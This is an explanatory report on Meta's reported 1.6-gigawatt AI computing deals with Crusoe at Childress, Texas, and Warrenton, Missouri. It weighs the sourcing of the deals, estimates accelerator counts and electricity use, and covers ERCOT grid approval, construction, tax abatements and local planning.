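# Meta's 1.6-gigawatt AI computing deals with Crusoe in Texas and Missouri

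## What did Meta agree to buy from Crusoe?

On 18 June 2026, Bloomberg reported that Meta was under contract to buy AI computing capacity from Crusoe, an American data-center developer. Two sites, in Childress, Texas, and Warrenton, Missouri, are to provide a total of about 1.6 gigawatts (GW). The industry describes the size of large data centers by their electricity use, which is measured in gigawatts. Neither company has published the contracts, and the price and delivery dates remain unknown.

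The press accounts do not settle whether the "computing capacity" in Meta's deals with Crusoe includes chips. The term can mean only a building with power and cooling, where the customer installs its own chips, or it can mean the chips as well. The difference involves a great deal of money. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Strikes New AI Computing Deals With Data Center Firm Crusoe* (2026), which carries the original story, says Meta is buying "computing capacity". The Next Web's *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe* treats the same deals as leasing. These are journalists' descriptions, and the contracts may use neither term.

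### The buyer and the seller

Meta develops its own AI models and had recently introduced its first paid chatbot subscription when the deals were reported. It also builds its own very large data centers. The biggest project, a campus of nearly 4,000 acres in Louisiana, may eventually reach 5 GW, about three times the Crusoe capacity. Singh's *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data center firm Crusoe*, published by Reuters, describes a Meta pledge of $600 billion for US infrastructure and jobs over three years, while Verdict describes a pledge of at least $600 billion for AI infrastructure over several years. Neither account gives the Crusoe deals' share of the total.

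Crusoe is much younger than Meta and far less well known. It started in 2018 as Crusoe Energy Systems, which put computers beside oil and gas wells and ran them on gas that had no other outlet. Bitcoin mining was an early use, according to the data-center tracker Baxtel's *Crusoe*. The company opened an AI cloud service in 2023 and sold its cryptocurrency business in March 2025, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Crusoe и Lancium построят в Техасе очередной гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД* (2026). It now builds and runs whole campuses for a few very large customers and rents out computing through Crusoe Cloud. Its best-known campus, in Abilene, Texas, serves Oracle and OpenAI. Meta could be buying from either business. The two specific sites and a figure above a gigawatt suggest the campus business, though that is an inference from scale.

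### Chips, buildings and gigawatts

A data center is one or more buildings that house computers along with the power supply, cooling and network links they need. In a data center designed for AI, most of the computing is done by accelerators, which are chips specialised for the calculations AI models depend on. Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, are the most familiar kind.

Accelerators are used for training and inference. Training creates a model by running huge amounts of data through the computers and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference means using a finished model, for instance to answer a question typed into a chatbot. Crusoe (2026) announced that the Childress campus would support hundreds of thousands of accelerators "for training or inference", which leaves the choice to the customer. The Next Web expected Meta to do both with its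 new capacity, which is a reasonable guess but does not come from Meta.

A hyperscaler runs data centers on the largest scale, as Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon do. A neocloud is a newer company whose main business is renting out AI computing, often to hyperscalers. ServerNews' *Crusoe обеспечит Meta 1,6 ГВт новых мощностей ЦОД* (2026) listed Meta's agreements with two neoclouds, worth $27 billion with Nebius and $21 billion with CoreWeave. Crusoe is only partly a neocloud. ServerNews calls it one because of its cloud service, whereas Bloomberg Law calls it a data center developer.

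A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW) and measures the rate at which a site uses electricity, not the total it uses over time. One gigawatt is about the output of a large power station. Singh used the common comparison of one gigawatt to the electricity use of 750,000 American homes, which makes 1.6 GW equivalent to about 1.2 million homes.

Electrical power is a more lasting measure of a computing order than a count of chips, because each new generation of accelerator does more work and usually draws more power. The grid connection changes slowly, and it limits how many chips of any kind the site can run. *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives both measures for a site that Crusoe is building for Microsoft. It projects 672 MW of power for the computers alone in the last quarter of 2027, and computing equal to about 1.5 million H100s, an older Nvidia accelerator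 commonly used as a yardstick. To convert megawatts to H100s, Epoch AI has to estimate which chips the owner will install and how efficient they are. Nobody has published that information for the Meta sites, so the electrical figure is the only one available.

### How good is the evidence?

Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter, who asked not to be named because the discussions were private. As a group, they said that Meta was under contract at Childress and Warrenton. Only "some of the people" gave the figure of roughly 1.6 GW, so the existence of the deals is somewhat better supported than their size.

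Reuters reported the story the same day but said it could not verify it independently, and that Meta and Crusoe did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Many other outlets carried the news over the next few days, but they were retelling Bloomberg's story and added very little to it. Verdict openly credited Bloomberg, while ServerNews relied on the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics, whose own headline marked the story as a report.

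Neither company appears to have confirmed the deals since. The Next Web noted that neither had commented in detail on the terms and that the figures did not come from an official announcement. The news aggregator Particle.news also said that neither had publicly confirmed the deals, although its headline, *Meta Reports Deals With Crusoe for About 1.6 Gigawatts of AI Compute*, presents Meta as the source. Baxtel's page on the first Childress building includes news from November 2026 but still cites only Bloomberg's June report for Meta's role there.

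Some outlets also mistook 18 June, the day Bloomberg published its report, for the day the companies signed. BTW Media's *Meta secures AI computing capacity from Crusoe* says Meta signed agreements "on June 18", and Particle.news says the two companies struck them "on Thursday", the weekday of the report. Bloomberg wrote only that Meta "is under contract", so the companies may have signed weeks or months earlier.

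Meta may have signed the contracts before 18 June. A Chinese-language account of the Bloomberg story (杨, *报道：Meta与Crusoe签署AI算力协议，锁定约1.6吉瓦数据中心容量*) adds that Crusoe had previously said both sites had contracted tenants, and Meta may already have been the tenant it meant. Meta's 1.6 GW is probably also part of the 4.9 GW for which Crusoe said earlier in June that it had signed customers, so adding the two figures risks counting the same capacity twice.

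### Is Meta the customer at Childress and Warrenton?

On 15 July 2026, four weeks after the Bloomberg story, Crusoe and the energy company Lancium announced a 1.0 GW campus at Childress. Lancium owns the land and will manage the energy infrastructure, and Crusoe will design, build and operate the data center. Crusoe described the customer only as "a leading hyperscale technology company". The Texas business site EnergyCapitalHTX and BTW Media didn't name the customer either.

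The June report and the announcement almost certainly concern the same campus. Both describe Crusoe building in the small Texas town of Childress, and Baxtel lists no other Crusoe project near there. The announced customer is of the kind Bloomberg's sources described, and the campus's capacity could fit within the 1.6 GW total.

Crusoe's July announcement does not single out Meta. Microsoft and Google are also hyperscalers and existing Crusoe customers, and another developer, IREN, is building data centers for Microsoft in Childress, less than two miles from Crusoe's site. Bloomberg's sources identified Meta, and their account is more credible because it matches the details Crusoe made public. It seems very likely that Meta is the customer at Childress, though neither company has said so.

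Warrenton's share of the 1.6 GW is uncertain. Subtracting Childress's 1.0 GW leaves 0.6 GW, but that is correct only if Meta is taking all of Childress and both figures measure the same thing. Crusoe's 1.0 GW is the capacity of the Childress campus's grid connection, while Bloomberg's 1.6 GW could be either grid capacity or the smaller amount of power that reaches the computers. The project tracker Cleanview also lists 450 MW for just one of the two data-center buildings planned at Warrenton, and two buildings of that size would total 0.9 GW. The tracker's figure could be wrong, or Meta could be taking only part of the site.

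Public filings do not confirm the tenant's identity either. In September 2026 Crusoe registered three buildings at Childress with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation under the name "Project Hyper". Baxtel, which reports the registration, cites only Bloomberg for Meta's role. Developers can register a building without identifying a tenant. The developer Integra assigned no tenant to an $8 billion data-center building at Quanah, Texas, that it registered with the same department that autumn.

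There is less evidence about the Warrenton site. *Residents fill information gaps as data centers come knocking* (2026), published by the Missouri public radio station KBIA three days before the Bloomberg story, reported that the city had approved the project's site plan and a 75% abatement of personal property tax. The article identifies Google and Amazon as the companies behind two campuses in neighbouring Montgomery County but names no company for Warrenton. This omission is weak evidence against Meta, because secrecy is common while such projects seek approval. Commissioners in Montgomery County told one resident that they had signed non-disclosure agreements, and residents first knew Google's campus there as "Project Spade", before the company was named.

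Some directories already show Meta as the tenant, but these listings probably don't provide the missing confirmation. Data Center Map's "lease" entry for Childress is dated 19 June 2026, the day after Bloomberg published, and simply repeats the news of the 1.6 GW deal. Data Center Map also lists Meta at Warrenton, most likely based on the same report.

In October 2026, *West Texas is getting another huge data center campus* (Udinmwen, 2026) covered Crusoe's plans for two buildings worth $4.8 billion at Jayton, in Kent County, Texas. The story's page title suggests that Meta "could end up leasing the capacity". This is speculation about a possible further deal and does not affect who will use Childress or Warrenton.

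| | Reported by Bloomberg from unnamed people | Stated by Crusoe | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Meta, at both sites | A "leading hyperscale technology company" at Childress; contracted tenants at both sites, according to 杨 | The tenant's name, on the record, at either site |
| Capacity | Roughly 1.6 GW in total | 1.0 GW grid connection at Childress | How Meta's total divides between the sites, and whether it includes cooling and electrical losses |
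| Contract | Meta "under contract" by 18 June 2026 | No terms | Signing date, length, and whether Crusoe supplies the chips |
| Price | No figure | No figure | What Meta will pay |
| Timing | No delivery date | Construction at Childress to begin in the third quarter of 2026 | When Meta can start using either site |

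## How much computing is 1.6 gigawatts?

With 1.6 GW, Meta's two sites could run roughly 370,000 to 680,000 of Nvidia's current accelerators, if that figure covers all the electricity the sites use, including cooling. If it covers only the power that reaches the computers, they could run about a quarter more. At full power for a year, the sites would use about 14 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 14 billion kilowatt-hours. These are estimates, and the chip counts depend heavily on which accelerator model Meta uses.

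### From the grid connection to the chip

Most large campuses get electricity through a grid connection, which the grid operator has approved up to a fixed limit called the grid capacity. A campus can use much less than this for years while its buildings fill up, or more if it has its own power source. At Childress, Crusoe plans a 1.0 GW grid connection, plus solar panels and energy storage behind the meter, meaning on the campus's side of the utility's electricity meter.

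Facility power is all the power the campus uses, from all sources. Transformers and wiring lose some of it as heat, and pumps, fans and chillers use a larger share. The rest, called the IT load, goes to the racks, the tall cabinets that hold the accelerators, ordinary processors and network equipment. Engineers express the overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is facility power divided by IT load. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that every watt reached the computers.

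In Nvidia's example of an AI data center that draws 100 MW from the grid, facility overhead takes 20 MW. That leaves 80 MW for the racks, which implies a PUE of 1.25. Losses in the racks take another 10 MW, and 10 MW more is wasted when equipment fails, jobs restart, or the system pauses to save its progress. The remaining 60 MW does useful AI work. The 80 MW figure is better for counting chips, because a chip waiting for a restart is still installed and still needs a power supply.

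PUE also varies with the weather. Nvidia's newest racks accept cooling liquid at 45°C, so outside air can often remove the heat without chillers. Hot days can still require chillers, though, and designers have to size the system for the worst hour. Crusoe's closed-loop cooling at Childress does not evaporate water, so it cannot shed heat that way in a Texas summer. A PUE of 1.25 is therefore a reasonable planning figure, though it may be too high as a yearly average. With 1.6 GW of facility power, the computers would get 1.45 GW at a PUE of 1.1 and 1.28 GW at 1.25.

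The headline figure for a Crusoe project can be well above its IT load. In March, Crusoe (2026) announced a 900 MW campus for Microsoft at Abilene, with two buildings designed for 336 MW of IT load each. Their combined IT load is the 672 MW in Epoch AI's projection, so the headline figure is 34% larger. The ratio is probably not a true PUE, because 900 MW is also the size of the on-site power plant, and such plants usually need spare capacity for when a generator is out of service. Crusoe does not explain the other 228 MW. If the same ratio applied to Meta's 1.6 GW, the computers would get about 1.2 GW.

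### Counting the accelerators

The GB300 NVL72 is an Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs. Lenovo, which sells a version of it, rates the rack at 135 kilowatts (kW) in normal operation and up to 155 kW at peak. Using the lower rating, the calculation has three steps:

1. Divide facility power by PUE: 1,600 MW ÷ 1.25 = 1,280 MW of IT load.
2. Divide the rack's power by its GPUs: 135 kW ÷ 72 = 1.875 kW for each GPU with its share of the rack.
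3. Divide the first result by the second: 1,280,000 kW ÷ 1.875 kW = about 683,000 GPUs.

At the peak rating, each GPU needs 2.15 kW and the total falls to about 595,000 GPUs. Both totals are slightly high because the IT load also includes storage and network switches outside these racks.

Vera Rubin NVL72, the next generation, also puts 72 GPUs in a rack but needs more power. Published figures for its power needs vary considerably. Nvidia plans for 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100 MW data center, which scales to 640,000 at 1.6 GW. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the server maker Supermicro, allows 5 MW for every 1,152 GPUs, or about 369,000 GPUs at 1.6 GW, with cooling sized for 227 kW per rack.

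Much of the gap probably comes from power-management software that Nvidia's figure assumes. Operators have traditionally reserved enough power for every rack to hit its maximum at the same time, which rarely happens. The software measures how much power each rack is drawing and lets other racks use the rest of its reservation, while keeping the group's total under a fixed limit. In one of Nvidia's examples, fixed reservations left 170 of 540 kW idle, and reclaiming that power made room for another rack. Nvidia projects that the software can fit up to 40% more Rubin GPUs into the same power. Without that gain, its figure of 40,000 GPUs per 100 MW would drop to about 29,000.

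| Hardware and assumption | Facility power per GPU | GPUs at 1.0 GW | GPUs at 1.6 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, normal rating, PUE 1.25 | 2.3 kW | 427,000 | 683,000 |
| GB300, peak rating, PUE 1.25 | 2.7 kW | 372,000 | 595,000 |
| Vera Rubin, Nvidia's plan with power management | 2.5 kW | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Vera Rubin, the same plan without the 40% gain | 3.5 kW | 286,000 | 457,000 |
| Vera Rubin, Supermicro's allowance | 4.3 kW | 230,000 | 369,000 |

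Supermicro's row assumes that its 5 MW includes cooling, which seems likely because cooling towers are part of the package. If the 5 MW covers only the IT load, the count at 1.6 GW falls below 300,000.

The number of racks a site can power also depends on its mix of work. According to Nvidia, a site that begins mainly with training may have to start with fewer racks, because training keeps each one closer to its maximum power draw. The operator can add racks as the work shifts towards inference, so Meta's sites could gain accelerators over the years without a larger power supply.

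All five estimates are consistent with Crusoe's statement that 1 GW at Childress will support "hundreds of thousands" of accelerators. This is a weak check, since anything from 200,000 to just under a million would fit, but it suggests that Crusoe has in mind large accelerators of roughly this kind.

If Bloomberg's 1.6 GW figure refers to IT load instead, the first step of the calculation is unnecessary. The GB300 count at the normal rating would then be about 853,000, and the sites would need around 2.0 GW in total to run them.

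### From chips to calculations

The number of accelerators is a poor measure of how much work they can do. Nvidia's specification for a 100 MW Vera Rubin data center lists 2 zettaflops for inference and 1.4 for training, where one zettaflop is 10²¹ arithmetic operations per second. At 1.6 GW, which is 16 times as much power, those figures would scale to 32 zettaflops for inference and about 22 for training.

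Both figures are theoretical peaks for calculations that store each number in four bits. With 16-bit numbers, which are more precise, the peak at 1.6 GW is only about 2.6 zettaflops. The inference figure also assumes that the chips can skip some multiplications by zero. Real jobs run below these peaks because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

Nvidia is supplying 27,500 Rubin GPUs to a Japanese project that it describes as the world's first national AI infrastructure. Meta's two sites could hold 13 to 23 times as many.

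Nvidia projects that its newer rack, Vera Rubin, will produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200, an earlier rack of the same format. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. That is Nvidia's best case, using a language model it chose. But even a much smaller gain would more than make up for the smaller number of chips shown in the table, so a Meta site with 370,000 Rubin GPUs could well outperform one with 680,000 of the older kind.

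### A year's electricity

Running at full load all year, the two campuses would use about 14 TWh of electricity (1.6 GW × 8,760 hours). Data centers worldwide used about 485 TWh in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The campuses would equal 2.9% of that, but their share will be smaller by the time they open because the world total is growing.

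No data center runs at its limit all year. The table assumes that 1.6 GW is the most the two sites can draw together and shows what happens when their average draw is lower.

| Average load | Electricity per year | Compared with all data centers in 2025 | Equivalent US homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.0 TWh | 2.9% | 1.2 million |
| 80% | 11.2 TWh | 2.3% | 960,000 |
| 60% | 8.4 TWh | 1.7% | 720,000 |

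In tests on typical inference work, Nvidia could cut the power reserved for a Vera Rubin rack from 136 kW to 101 kW without slowing the work, which suggests that the rack needed no more than about three quarters of its original reservation on average. An operator that reserves power in the old way might therefore average well below full load, but one with the new software would use the spare power for more racks, raising its yearly consumption back towards 14 TWh.

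Consumption will be lower in the first years. Cleanview does not expect one of the two Warrenton buildings to operate until 2029. But consumption could eventually exceed 14 TWh a year. If 1.6 GW is the IT load and the PUE is 1.25, the sites would use up to 17.5 TWh a year.

Asianet Newsable and other outlets said one gigawatt could power 750,000 US homes, which assumes each home uses an average of 1.33 kW, or about 11,700 kilowatt-hours a year. This is a fair measure of energy, but it compares a household's average use with a data center's maximum. On a hot evening, with air conditioners running, a home draws several times its average, so 1.6 GW would supply far fewer homes.

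### Do the two sites add up?

Neither company has published a split of the 1.6 GW, and the figures available for each site may not measure the same thing.

Crusoe gives 1.0 GW for Childress, but Datacenter Dynamics may have reported 1.4 GW. ServerNews describes a one-gigawatt campus, yet the Datacenter Dynamics article it cites has "14gw" in its web address. The address is weak evidence, and it may preserve an early error.

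Doubling Cleanview's figure of 450 MW for one Warrenton building assumes that the two buildings are alike. Data Center Map's *Crusoe Warrenton Campus* supports this assumption, listing each building at 805,000 square feet.

| Childress | Warrenton | Total | Fit with roughly 1.6 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 GW | 0.45 GW (one building) | 1.45 GW | A little low |
| 1.0 GW | 0.6 GW (no source) | 1.6 GW | Exact, because 0.6 GW is simply the remainder |
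| 1.0 GW | 0.9 GW (both buildings) | 1.9 GW | Too high as facility power; about 1.5 GW as IT load |
| 1.4 GW | 0.45 GW (one building) | 1.85 GW | Too high as facility power; about 1.5 GW as IT load |
| 1.4 GW | 0.9 GW (both buildings) | 2.3 GW | Too high as facility power; 1.7 to 1.8 GW as IT load |

The IT-load figures use a PUE of 1.25, except that the lower figure in the last row uses the 34% gap from Abilene.

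The simplest explanations are that Meta is taking all of Childress and about two thirds of Warrenton, or that the Warrenton buildings use less power than Cleanview lists. Either would give 1.6 GW without assuming that the figures measure different things.

Crusoe may also be repeating one building design. Baxtel reports three buildings at Childress, and the first, at about 806,000 square feet, is almost exactly the size of those at Warrenton. Dividing 1.0 GW among three buildings gives 333 MW each, very close to the 336 MW of IT load in each of Microsoft's Abilene buildings. The 450 MW listed at Warrenton is exactly half of Abilene's 900 MW headline figure. Five buildings with 336 MW of IT load would total 1.68 GW. Three with 450 MW of facility power would total 1.35 GW, which might explain the stray "14gw".

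This version accounts for nearly all the numbers, but three buildings that needed 1.35 GW would exceed the 1.0 GW grid connection at Childress, which Baxtel says the Texas grid operator ERCOT has approved. Solar panels and batteries could make up the difference for part of the day but would struggle to do so around the clock. Cleanview may also have based its Warrenton estimate on Abilene, in which case the match between the two would not be evidence.

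Crusoe (2026) reported 4.9 GW under contract across five campuses and its cloud service, which sets a loose upper limit on the capacity of Meta's two sites. The two Abilene campuses account for 2.1 GW. The other 2.8 GW is shared by Meta's sites in Childress and Missouri (presumably Warrenton), another Texas campus and the cloud service. If Meta's sites total 1.6 GW, 1.2 GW remains for that other campus and the cloud service, and if they total 1.9 GW, 0.9 GW remains. A total of 2.3 GW would leave only 0.5 GW, which looks tight for a large campus and a cloud business together.

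## What is being built in Childress, Texas?

Crusoe is building three single-storey data centers on 270 acres in southeast Childress County. Work on the first began in July 2026, with completion due in February 2028, according to Baxtel. Two data-center directories report that the grid operator has approved the campus's full 1.0 GW connection. That is plausible, but neither directory cites a document.

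### The site and the division of work

The campus lies south of US Highway 287, about nine miles from the town of Childress. Childress is well west of Wichita Falls, although EnergyCapitalHTX's *Woodlands-based Lancium teams up on West Texas data center campus* places the campus east of that city.

Lancium owns the land, secures the grid connection and manages the site's energy. Crusoe is responsible for the data center itself. The two companies first divided the work this way at Abilene. According to Baxtel, Crusoe does not own the first building, so Lancium may own more than the land, though Crusoe mentioned only the land in its announcement.

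This arrangement lets Lancium start on the power supply long before construction begins. Childress County created a tax zone for Lancium's campus in February 2025, 17 months before the companies announced the data center. The arrangement also makes the customer depend on both companies, since a finished building can't operate until Lancium can supply it with electricity.

Lancium was founded in 2017 and has raised $1.25 billion, according to EnergyCapitalHTX. It originally aimed to bring large electricity users to places with plenty of wind and solar power, and to vary their consumption as prices changed. Lancium's *765 kV* (2025), a set of slides for Texas regulators, describes software that manages hundreds of megawatts of demand in this way. At Childress, the company will also manage solar panels and batteries.

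Neither company has given the size of the solar plant. Solar farms typically need five to ten acres per megawatt, so panels covering all 270 acres would produce only about 27 to 54 MW at peak. A larger plant would have to use neighbouring land, of which Lancium has plenty. The county's tax zone covers about 3,720 acres, according to Baxtel's *Lancium* page, and Crusoe's campus takes up 7% of that.

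Lancium once had much bigger plans for the site. An earlier version of Baxtel's *Lancium* page describes up to ten data centers at $4 billion each, or about $13.3 million per megawatt, which implies roughly 300 MW per building and 3 GW in all. Three such buildings would need about 900 MW, close to the capacity Crusoe has announced. The other seven remain possible, but Baxtel now lists only a "prospective expansion".

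IREN's campus, just to the north, is a separate project. IREN owns its 420 acres and has its own high-voltage grid connection, according to Baxtel's *Lancium* listing for a possible expansion site. IREN started there with Bitcoin mining halls. It is converting them to air-cooled AI computing and adding six liquid-cooled buildings called Horizon, at least four of them for Microsoft. News about "the Childress data center" can therefore refer to either campus, and IREN's progress does not show how far along Crusoe is.

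### Connecting to the Texas grid

The local utility, AEP Texas, will connect the campus through a nearby 345-kilovolt substation called Tesla (unrelated to the carmaker). Baxtel reports that the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, plans a new terminal at Tesla for the campus and a new substation, Nikola, for later phases.

Until 2026, the utility studied each large request separately and sent the results to ERCOT for review. These studies test whether existing lines can carry the extra power and whether the grid stays stable if a line or power station suddenly fails. The process could not keep up with the number of requests. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that requests totalled 439 GW by May 2026, five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met, and that about 89% of the projects were data centers. Energy experts doubt that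 developers will build all of the projects.

The state's Public Utility Commission approved a new process on 18 June 2026, according to its release, published by San Saba News as *PUCT approves new ERCOT process to manage electricity requests from data centers* (2026). ERCOT will now study projects of 75 MW or more in batches, which Utility Dive contrasts with "lengthy and repetitive" project-by-project reviews. ERCOT expects to finish the transmission plan for the first group, called Batch Zero, in fall 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026).

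How the new process affects a project depends on how far the project had got by 10 July 2026. *ERCOT Approves Implementing New “Batch Zero Process” for Large Load Interconnections*, a client note from the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher (Wilson, Forbush and Grostefon, 2026), sets out the rules. A "Base Load" has already passed its studies or started drawing power, and ERCOT will not reopen its case. A "Studied Load" has made progress but must go through the new study, which sets how much power it can count on each year. For many projects, that will be well below what they asked for.

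A Studied Load can get more power in two ways. It can agree to follow ERCOT's moment-to-moment instructions on how much to consume, and then it may run at full power when the grid has room. Lancium has set up what it calls the first load-only site of this kind. Alternatively, a Studied Load can build generation on site and accept a fixed limit on what it takes from the grid. ERCOT calculates that limit assuming the on-site generation is off, so solar panels at Childress would not raise it, but they could power additional computers when the sun is out.

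### Is the full gigawatt approved?

Data Center Map's *Crusoe Childress Campus* describes a 1 GW connection with "full approval from ERCOT", and Baxtel also lists it as approved. Data Center Map's entry is not very reliable, because it gives a street address that differs from Baxtel's while also stating that the exact location is not public.

Crusoe is more cautious in its announcement, which describes "1 GW grid-connected capacity" at full scale and says Lancium is responsible for securing the connection, but doesn't mention ERCOT's approval. By contrast, Lancium's 2025 slides described 1,200 MW at Abilene as "fully approved by AEP and ERCOT".

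If the listings are right, Childress should be a Base Load. Construction had barely begun, so the project could not have qualified by drawing power before the July deadline. It would have needed either completed studies that ERCOT accepted as valid or a place in one of ERCOT's earlier stability assessments. ERCOT was due to notify utilities of each project's class by 7 August 2026, but Childress's class is not public.

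That construction has started is modest evidence that the power connection was approved, since few companies would put up three buildings of this size without a good idea of where the power would come from. But a developer could also start while expecting to get part of the gigawatt at first and the rest later. Even an approved connection still has to be built, so approval would not show when the full gigawatt will be available.

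### Rules for very large users

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025 to deal with customers of this size. The law requires the Public Utility Commission to set connection standards for sites above 75 MW, partly to limit "stranded infrastructure costs", according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. These arise when a utility builds lines for a data center that never opens or uses less power than expected, leaving other customers to pay for them. A committee version of the bill requires large users to contribute to the cost of connecting them.

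The commission published a draft of the standards on 12 March 2026. The draft would impose large financial obligations and require developers to disclose more about their plans, according to Boldt, a lawyer at Greenberg Traurig. The final rule was to cover study fees, proof that the developer controls the site, and requirements for backup generation, among other subjects, according to a summary on Mondaq. Lancium can easily show control of the land. It is less clear whether the project would meet the backup requirements, because Crusoe has announced solar panels and storage at Childress but no generators.

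Another rule covers faults on the grid. If voltage dips briefly, data centers may all switch to backup power at once, and the sudden loss of several gigawatts of demand can disrupt the rest of the system. On 9 July 2026 the commission voted 5–0 for requirements meant to keep data centers connected through such events. *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (Webb, 2026) reports that technology companies say compliance could cost them billions of dollars.

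### New power lines for the region

The Crusoe campus accounts for a small part of the demand that utilities expect around Childress. AEPSC (2026), the service company of AEP Texas's parent group, counts 7.75 GW of additional load at the Tesla substation and 26.9 GW across the wider region, almost a third of the Texas grid's record demand. AEPSC does not name the customers, so it is unclear whether its total includes Crusoe's gigawatt.

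To serve them, AEPSC proposes a loop of 765-kilovolt lines, which carry far more power than the existing 345-kilovolt ones. The plan would cost $11.485 billion and includes about 632 miles of new line, a 765-kilovolt extension at Tesla, and equipment to steady the voltage there. The utilities still need new rights of way and state permission. The engineers modelled the grid as it would be in 2031, three years after the first Crusoe building is due. If the campus needs the new lines to reach its full gigawatt, it could wait a long time. A Base Load approval for the full gigawatt would make a long wait less likely.

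Lancium lobbied for a similar network in 2025. The Brattle Group, working for Lancium, estimated that it would cost $8.7 billion and would not raise other customers' transmission rates if it attracted at least 18 GW of new demand. With only 12 GW, rates would go up. If the network's yearly cost grew in line with the newer $11.485 billion estimate, the break-even point would rise to about 24 GW. AEP Texas has signed letters of agreement for more than 25 GW, which leaves little room for projects to drop out. This comparison is rough because the two plans have different routes.

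### Construction and cost

The July start met Crusoe's third-quarter target, and Baxtel now lists all three buildings as under construction. The architecture firm HKS designed the first building, which will contain data halls, offices and support space.

The first computers may start running before the February 2028 completion date. Baxtel also lists the site as planned for 2027, with expansions through 2028 or 2029 depending on the page. Both 2027 and February 2028 could be right if Crusoe opens some halls before it finishes the building. As of July, the companies had not disclosed a target operating date or the capacity of the first phase, according to BTW Media.

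Dates in Texas building registrations are also only estimates. Crusoe has registered two buildings of almost the same size at Goodnight, another of its Texas campuses. The Energy Mag's *Crusoe Plans $1B Texas AI Data Center Expansion, Pursues Nuclear Power* (2026) lists a start date of 25 May and a completion date of 1 August for one of them. Ten weeks is far too short to build an 805,000-square-foot data center, so the filing probably covers only part of the work or contains an error.

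Baxtel gives no cost for the Childress buildings, and registrations elsewhere in the region are a poor guide.

| Registered project | Floor area | Stated cost | Cost per square foot | Same rate at Childress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crusoe at Goodnight, one building | 805,000 sq ft | $500 million | $620 | $1.5 billion |
| Crusoe at Jayton, two buildings | 1.5 million sq ft | $4.8 billion | $3,200 | $7.7 billion |
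| Integra at Quanah, one building | 288,000 sq ft | $8 billion | $27,700 | $67 billion |

The last column assumes three buildings of 806,000 square feet. The Jayton floor area comes from Udinmwen. The developers are almost certainly counting different things. The Goodnight figure could cover little more than the building, while the Quanah figure is so high that it may include the computers.

Cost per megawatt is a better basis for an estimate. At Lancium's earlier figure of $13.3 million per megawatt, a 1 GW campus would cost about $13 billion. Lancium's slides list the "total real assets" in each Abilene building at $6 billion, or $40 million per megawatt. At that rate, Childress would cost $40 billion, though the higher figure probably includes the chips.

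### Taxes, water and local opinion

In March 2025, Childress County approved ten phases of tax abatements for Lancium's campus, which excuse the property owner from some local tax for a fixed period. Lancium's early plan had ten data centers, so each building may have been meant to get its own abatement. The rate and length of the abatements are not public, so the county's revenue from the campus can't be calculated.

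Tax agreements matter more than usual in Texas because counties have few other powers over data centers. RFD-TV's *Texas County Uses Tax Incentives to Steer Data Center Development* reports that Floyd County commissioners, who are considering an Amazon campus, want to use a tax abatement to require air-cooled systems to protect groundwater. Whether Childress County obtained similar conditions is unknown.

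The closed-loop cooling system does not evaporate water, so it should need little more than occasional top-ups after the first filling. The companies have promised to invest in local water infrastructure, but they have not said how much water the site will need, where it will come from, or how much they will spend.

Crusoe promises more than 100 permanent jobs in Childress, few for such a large project, and thousands during construction. Lancium's 2025 slides cite an OpenAI estimate of 4,000 jobs at a 5 GW data center, or 800 per gigawatt, about eight times Crusoe's minimum for Childress. Construction will bring a larger but temporary change to the county, which has fewer than 7,000 people. Thousands of workers will need somewhere to live, which may be why the companies promised local support for housing as well as education and emergency services.

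County officials have backed the project, and Red River Sun's *Childress County announces partnership with Lancium for development of Lancium Clean Campus* reported their approval as a partnership with Lancium. The company's chief executive, Michael McNamara, has said it will work with local people to address the community's "broader needs".

No prominent opposition has emerged in Childress, but Lancium faced long questioning over a different campus in neighbouring Hall County. Dozens of people attended a three-and-a-half-hour town hall in Turkey, Texas, in June 2025, according to the Caprock Courier. Residents spoke again four days later, before county commissioners voted on a tax abatement.

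## What is planned in Warrenton, Missouri?

Crusoe plans to build two data centers on about 337 acres in Warrenton, a city of fewer than 10,000 people west of St. Louis. The city council, called the Board of Aldermen, approved the site plan on 20 January 2026 and a large tax break by mid-April. Local opponents have not stopped the project, but it seems to be well behind the Childress project. Data-center directories list the Warrenton site as planned, and it is unclear which utility will supply its electricity.

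### The approved plan

Each data center would have 805,000 square feet of floor space. According to Kukuljan's *Data center developers look to rural Missouri for acreage*, the plan also includes a 40,000-square-foot administration building, stormwater basins, an electrical substation and 12 emergency generators. High-voltage lines would enter the site at a switchyard, and the substation would lower the voltage for the buildings. The two data centers and the administration building would have a combined floor area of about 38 acres, or 11% of the site's area, so Crusoe would have room to expand if the city allowed it.

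Twelve generators could power only a small part of the campus. Large diesel generators typically produce 2 to 3 MW each, so 12 would supply at most about 36 MW, or 8% of the 450 MW that Cleanview lists for one building. That could keep pumps, controls and network equipment running, but not the accelerators, so most of the computing would probably stop in a power cut. Training can resume later from saved progress, but chatbot users would need another data center to take over.

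The aldermen granted a conditional use permit, which allows a specific use of land if the owner meets set conditions. Crusoe has to plant more trees, use shorter light poles and keep within noise limits, according to Data Center Map. The noise limits probably matter most to neighbours, because cooling fans run day and night.

Crusoe also needs further reviews and permits before construction can start. A project like this in Missouri would normally need building permits, a state permit for stormwater from the cleared land and probably an air permit for the generators.

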